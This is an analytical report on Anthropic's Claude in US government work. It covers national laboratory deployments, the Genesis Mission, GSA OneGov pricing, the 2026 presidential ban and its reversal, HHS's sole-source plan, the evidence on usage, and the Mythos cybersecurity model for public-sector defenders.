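The closest thing to a measurement of Claude's value to the laboratories comes from an earlier session at Argonne National Laboratory with a competitor's model. In November 2024, Argonne collected 180 conversations between its researchers and OpenAI's o1-preview. *EAIRA* (2025) reports that 82% of respondents considered such models very important or critical to their team's success, while 59% thought they noticeably or significantly improved productivity. About half compared the models to PhD students or postdocs. The researchers formed these opinions in a day, and *EAIRA* acknowledges that the ratings did not identify which scientific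 skills the model had or lacked. No comparable ratings of Claude from the February event have been published, so the main evidence of its value to the laboratories is that they decided to keep using it.

### Lawrence Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California made the largest of those decisions in July 2025, when it gave its whole staff of about 10,000 access to Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organisations. This followed a pilot and a March event where about 3,200 employees saw what Claude could do.

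Livermore's work includes nuclear deterrence, fusion energy and materials science. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* lists the teams that Claude supports, including a centre that tracks nuclear, chemical and biological releases into the atmosphere, fusion researchers, and programmers who optimise code for the laboratory's supercomputers. Anthropic said that Claude can take in hundreds of documents or more than 100,000 lines of code at once, and that it would save time on routine paperwork.

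These are all potential uses of Claude. The figure of 10,000 is the number of people who could log in. Anthropic did not say how many used Claude regularly or how many hours it saved, and it cited no research result that depended on Claude.

Security rules also limited how Livermore staff could use Claude for Enterprise. Anthropic wrote of teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", but Claude for Enterprise is not Claude Gov. Livermore was still waiting for a FedRAMP High version for its more sensitive unclassified data, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab*. Staff therefore could not use the product for the lab's most secret work, on the weapons themselves.

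That restriction spares Anthropic a problem. A weapons physicist at Livermore might ask, in good faith, the sort of question that the nuclear classifier is designed to detect. The text would be the same whoever typed it, so on a system cleared for such work, Anthropic would have to rely on the laboratory to control who can log in.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. On 18 December Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" with the department as part of the programme.

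The Department of Energy described the relationship more cautiously. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic among 24 organisations "interested in collaborating" that had signed memorandums of understanding. Such memorandums usually record an intention to work together without committing either side to buy or deliver anything. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Palantir also signed. Some signatories, including Anthropic, already had projects with the department, while others had only answered a request for information.

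Most of the rest was a proposal. Anthropic wrote that it "seeks to provide" researchers with Claude and a team of its engineers, who could build three kinds of tools:

- agents, which carry out tasks for the user, for the department's highest-priority problems
- connections between Claude and scientific instruments, using a standard called the Model Context Protocol
- packaged instructions, called Skills, that give Claude expertise in particular scientific workflows

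Anthropic hoped that Claude would search fifty years of the Department of Energy's research for patterns that people had missed, speed up drug discovery and help warn of pandemics early. It wrote of "potential future arrangements" and said that the partnership could affect all 17 national laboratories. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that the belief that AI can transform research "gets tested" in programmes like Genesis.

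Anthropic also suggested using Claude to speed up the permit reviews that hold back new energy projects. This is more contentious than searching old papers. The AI Now Institute had just published a report on the undermining of nuclear regulation, which examined the use of generative AI to speed up nuclear licensing, among other practices. Anthropic listed faster permitting alongside nuclear research, though it did not specifically propose that Claude should license reactors. A missed error in a safety case could do far more harm than one in a literature search.

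### After the president's order

Claude was available at Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley when the president told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). FedScoop reported that Idaho National Laboratory was testing it for coding. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The department did not answer questions about its plans for phasing Claude out. Buntz's *Can your lab still use Claude?* (2026) found that federally funded laboratories elsewhere were unsure whether they could keep using it.

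The order posed less of a threat to the nuclear classifier, which runs on Anthropic's own traffic and does not need a government customer. But Anthropic could lose NNSA's help, and without it the company would struggle to update the classifier's indicators or test new models against classified knowledge.

The March injunction blocked the order but did not require any laboratory to resume using Claude. There are some signs that relations with the Department of Energy recovered. In July 2026, representatives of Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and AMD sat on a panel at a training day for eight of the department's laboratories and sites, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic* (2026). But Anthropic's participation does not prove that anyone was using Claude, and the only commercial tool a participant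 mentioned by name was OpenAI's Codex.

The stronger sign came on 8 October, when the White House announced that 11 companies, including Anthropic, had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium. Less than eight months earlier, the president had called Anthropic's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs". *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, which leaves about $700 million from the other eight companies, including Anthropic and Google. Because the companies are contributing to the government's programme, the pledge shows that Anthropic was welcome as a donor, but does not necessarily show that it was trusted as a supplier.

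By its first anniversary in November 2026, the programme had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project, led by Idaho National Laboratory, will apply AI to nuclear plants from design and licensing through operation. The department's totals cover all partners and do not separate Claude's contribution.

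## The $1 offer and Claude in civilian agencies

The national laboratories adopted Claude one at a time, but in August 2025 Anthropic offered it to the whole civilian government at $1 per agency for a year.

### How agencies buy software

A federal agency that wants new software can negotiate its own contract, which is slow, or order from one that already exists. The main one is the Multiple Award Schedule, run by the General Services Administration (GSA). A supplier agrees on prices and legal terms with the GSA once, and agencies can then order without negotiating them again. Sales through the schedule exceeded $52.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the GSA.

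On 5 August 2025 the GSA added Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to the schedule. A listing makes a product easier to buy but not necessarily cheap. The GSA negotiates prices for the whole government through its OneGov programme.

### What a dollar bought

The OneGov deal with Anthropic followed on 12 August. Each participating agency could use Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, the version for sensitive unclassified work, for up to a year. Anthropic would also provide technical support.

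The GSA promised "frontier models with continuous updates", but reseller Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* limited the offer to the Haiku and Sonnet models, which left out Opus, Anthropic's most capable line at the time. It also limited the offer to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts, so the Pentagon could not use it.

Executive agencies could order from the schedule straight away. Congress and the judiciary had to approve the offer for themselves and buy through their own contracts.

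OpenAI had offered ChatGPT Enterprise a week earlier, also for $1 per agency for a year, but only to the executive branch, so Anthropic's offer reached more of the government. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI added introductory training, a community for government users, and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. For those 60 days at least, OpenAI's offer was more generous than Anthropic's in access to its best models. Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that Google charged even less, $0.47 per agency.

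### Why so cheap

Amodei said American leadership in AI required that government institutions have the most capable and secure tools. Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said agencies shouldn't have to choose between capability and affordability. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* had argued that the company's safety testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to public-sector work.

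The GSA presented the deal as a way to carry out the president's AI Action Plan and modernise the government. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its purchasing arm, had said the GSA was looking for models free from "ideological bias". Six months later the president denounced Anthropic as radical left and woke.

None of these statements mentioned the commercial reason for giving a product away. According to Axios, the big AI companies sold to the government cheaply in the hope of wide adoption. Once staff build their work around a tool, the agency finds it hard to leave when the price goes up. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, has written about this risk of "vendor lock-in" in AI purchasing.

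A related objection is that near-free offers shut out competitors. OpenAI and Google have a weak case here because they made similar offers, but a smaller company that could not afford to give its product away for a year would have a stronger one. Laura Stanton, the acting head of the GSA's purchasing arm in 2026, said OneGov was meant to "expand choice, increase competition, and deliver value for taxpayers", and invited more AI companies to take part. She did not say in that statement what happens to an agency once it depends on one of them.

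### The cancellation

On 27 February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, the GSA removed Anthropic from the schedule and from USAi, a shared service, free at the time, where agencies could try models from several companies. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that Gruenbaum announced he had also ended the OneGov deal for all three branches. That went further than the president's order, which was addressed to federal agencies and not to Congress or the courts.

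Besides the GSA, three departments publicly confirmed that they were dropping Claude:

- **Health and Human Services (HHS)** had given Claude to all its staff in December 2025. Its deputy chief AI officer told them by email that the department was disabling it but would keep their user histories. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini.
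- **The State Department** said it was taking immediate steps to comply. Its consular bureau had placed an $18,960 order with Anthropic that same month, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026).
- **The Treasury** said it would stop using all Anthropic products.

This list is probably incomplete. The Office of Personnel Management had been running a pilot, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used Claude to help plan a rover's drive on Mars. On the night of the order, FedScoop asked nearly 20 other agencies about their plans and got no immediate answers, according to its article *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

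HHS told its staff that they could still use ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini. At that point, at least, the cheap deals had made it easier for the department to leave Anthropic, because it already had two alternatives.

### The return

On 26 March Judge Lin issued an injunction blocking the president's order, but she put the injunction on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). On 3 April the GSA withdrew its February announcement and said it would return to the arrangements in place before the ban. It restored Anthropic's models to the schedule, to its services for other agencies and to its own chatbot, GSA Chat. Three days later, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) reported that workers who had lost Claude for Government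 were being told they could use it again.

No agency had to resume using Claude, but some did. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it through Carahsoft in May and July, and HHS was using it again by October. It is unclear whether the State Department and the Treasury did.

Officials' public statements left the government's position unclear. On 2 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day Emil Michael of the Pentagon posted that the company was still designated a supply chain risk. In FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), the law professor Simona Grossi, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned that such mixed messages could deter other customers, who might fear becoming the administration's next target. Meanwhile, the Energy Department's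 top IT official said that "everybody wants" Claude.

### Had HHS become dependent?

On 19 October HHS gave notice that it planned to award Anthropic a contract without competition. The department said only Claude could meet its needs, because it had to continue its existing Claude deployment. It listed those needs as chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls.

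Tillipman told FedScoop that this looked like an admission of dependence. She said the listed services were fairly general and questioned the claim that only one company could provide them. She suspected the real reasoning was "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going". HHS and Anthropic did not respond to FedScoop's questions, according to its article *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). In the notice, HHS called the award a limited, interim measure and said it would later hold a competition and choose several suppliers.

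Within months of returning to Claude, HHS was telling suppliers that no other product would do. That claim is hard to accept, because the department had switched Claude off in February and sent its staff to two competitors, so it could evidently manage without it. For a general-purpose chatbot, lock-in may have less to do with technology than with the trouble of moving thousands of people to another product. The $1 price was also about to end, so HHS was preparing to pay Anthropic more than a nominal price without first seeking other bids.

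### From a flat fee to a meter

Carahsoft's listing had the $1 offer ending on 10 August 2026. By September the GSA's end date was the 30th, and Anthropic then extended it to 31 October, as Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reported. (FedScoop's 2026 articles often give the price as $1 per user, but the GSA's original announcement set it per agency.)

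On 27 October the GSA and Anthropic announced a replacement for the $1 offer. Government customers get 40% off Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, the interface that lets programmers build Claude into their own software. They pay for what they use, with no minimum. State, local, tribal and territorial governments are also eligible.

| Company | First OneGov offer | Offer in late 2026 |
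| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency for a year | 40% off, pay for use, no minimum |
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off, pay for use, no minimum, until the end of 2028 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | First offer extended again in November |

OpenAI's discount is larger and also covers state and local governments, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). That doesn't necessarily make OpenAI cheaper, because the two companies have different list prices and their models may use different amounts of text to do the same job. Anthropic has also given a government more than 40% off. California's state government got a 50% discount in June, according to *California government will get half price Claude AI* (Collins, 2026).

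The change in pricing method may matter more to agencies than the discount. Under the $1 deal, an agency paid $1 however much its staff used Claude. Now its bill grows with every token, the small chunk of text by which AI companies measure use. The agency avoids paying for unused licences, but it has to predict its staff's use a year ahead to set a budget. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that costs are hard to predict because suppliers are not open about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, added that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill.

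### What a $1 billion saving means

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) puts the estimated saving to the government at $1 billion. If that saving is the 40% discount, the rest follows:

- List price of the expected use: $1 billion ÷ 0.4 = $2.5 billion
- What governments would pay: $2.5 billion − $1 billion = $1.5 billion

The estimate is also a sales forecast. Anthropic gave no period for it and did not explain the calculation. $1.5 billion in a single year would be far more than the several hundred million dollars of public-sector revenue that Anthropic had expected for 2026 before the dispute. One guess is that the estimate covers the 26 months to the end of 2028, when OpenAI's deal expires. That would come to about $690 million a year, which is easier to believe.

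A discount saves money only on things the buyer would otherwise have bought at full price, and many agencies would presumably have bought less Claude, negotiated their own discount or chosen a competitor. The same problem affects the GSA's claim that OneGov has saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. If the GSA counted the full list price of products it got for $1, an unused licence would add as much to the total as one used daily.

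### How much agencies use Claude

Claude for Government became generally available on 30 September 2026, more than a year after the GSA began offering it. Anthropic's *Claude for Government is now generally available* also announced early access to Claude Code, its programming tool, and to a version of Claude for Microsoft 365. Anthropic says the government product now has nearly all the features of the commercial one.

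In October Anthropic reported that about 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude, though an "organisation" might be a federal department or a small county office. It also reported that weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February, and use across federal civilian agencies about twentyfold in a year. Anthropic did not give the number of users, so eightfold growth could mean an increase from 500 people to 4,000 or from 50,000 to 400,000. If it counted from the end of February, when agencies were switching Claude off, some of the growth is people returning.

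Anthropic's most detailed example is a four-week pilot in Utah, where the state gave Claude Code to 34 developers in 10 agencies. Anthropic reported that 80% had it working within 30 minutes and that 71% said they had saved at least 20 hours by the end. Twenty hours over four weeks is an eighth of normal working time, which would be a substantial gain from a tool the developers had just started using.

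But the developers estimated the savings themselves, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without help. Anthropic mentioned no comparison group and no check on code quality. With 34 people, chance alone could move the 71% by about 15 percentage points either way. The pilot is decent evidence that state developers can get Claude Code running quickly and that most of them liked the results, but much weaker evidence of how many hours the tool saves.

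The other examples are more dramatic but harder to check, because Anthropic did not name the agencies. One state's IT chief said the team had responded to a ransomware attack in 8 minutes instead of the usual two or three days. In another example, a developer moved nearly 900 pieces of software interface to a new framework in two days, on a project planned to take a month. Such cases can show that Claude has been very useful in a government office at least once, but not how often, since Anthropic picked them and had no reason to publish the projects that failed.

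Independent records include the inventories agencies publish of their AI uses. The latest ones show Commerce Department staff using Claude for Government to write analytical reports and make charts. Customs and Border Protection lists Anthropic among the suppliers behind its tools for summarising documents and generating content. An inventory entry confirms that a use exists, but not how many people rely on it or whether it works. Purchase records, such as the State Department's $18,960 order, show what an agency agreed to pay.

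The new contracts may provide better data. OpenAI's agreement requires it to give the GSA figures on use and cost savings, with a review after a year. Anthropic did not mention such a requirement in its announcement. If the GSA collected the same figures from every supplier and published them, outsiders could compare what agencies pay with what they use.

### Mythos for cyber defenders

On 30 November Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.2, its most advanced cybersecurity model, available to public-sector security teams in Amazon's GovCloud. They can use it on data covered by ITAR, the US export rules for military technology. The less powerful Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are available for the same work.

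Mythos looks for flaws in software, including minor ones that an attacker could combine to take over a system. A team that checks one service at a time can easily miss these combinations. The same ability would be just as useful to attackers, so Anthropic restricts access to it. The person in charge of an agency's account applies through the company's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals more advanced capabilities and blocks fewer of their requests. Anthropic had relaxed Claude Gov's refusals for similar reasons.

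There is some evidence that the model finds real problems. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) says that some organisations in an earlier, restricted programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. At Booz Allen, a large government contractor that took part, one analyst used an earlier Mythos model to review eight working systems in twelve days, which the company said would normally have taken a larger team several months. According to Anthropic, a federal security team also used Mythos to find and fix a flaw that human testers had missed a month earlier and that could have let an attacker take over a critical system.

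The 129,000 figure is the number of flaws found, not the number fixed. Agencies with small security teams may struggle to check and install that many repairs, and finding the flaws does not make their systems safer until they do.
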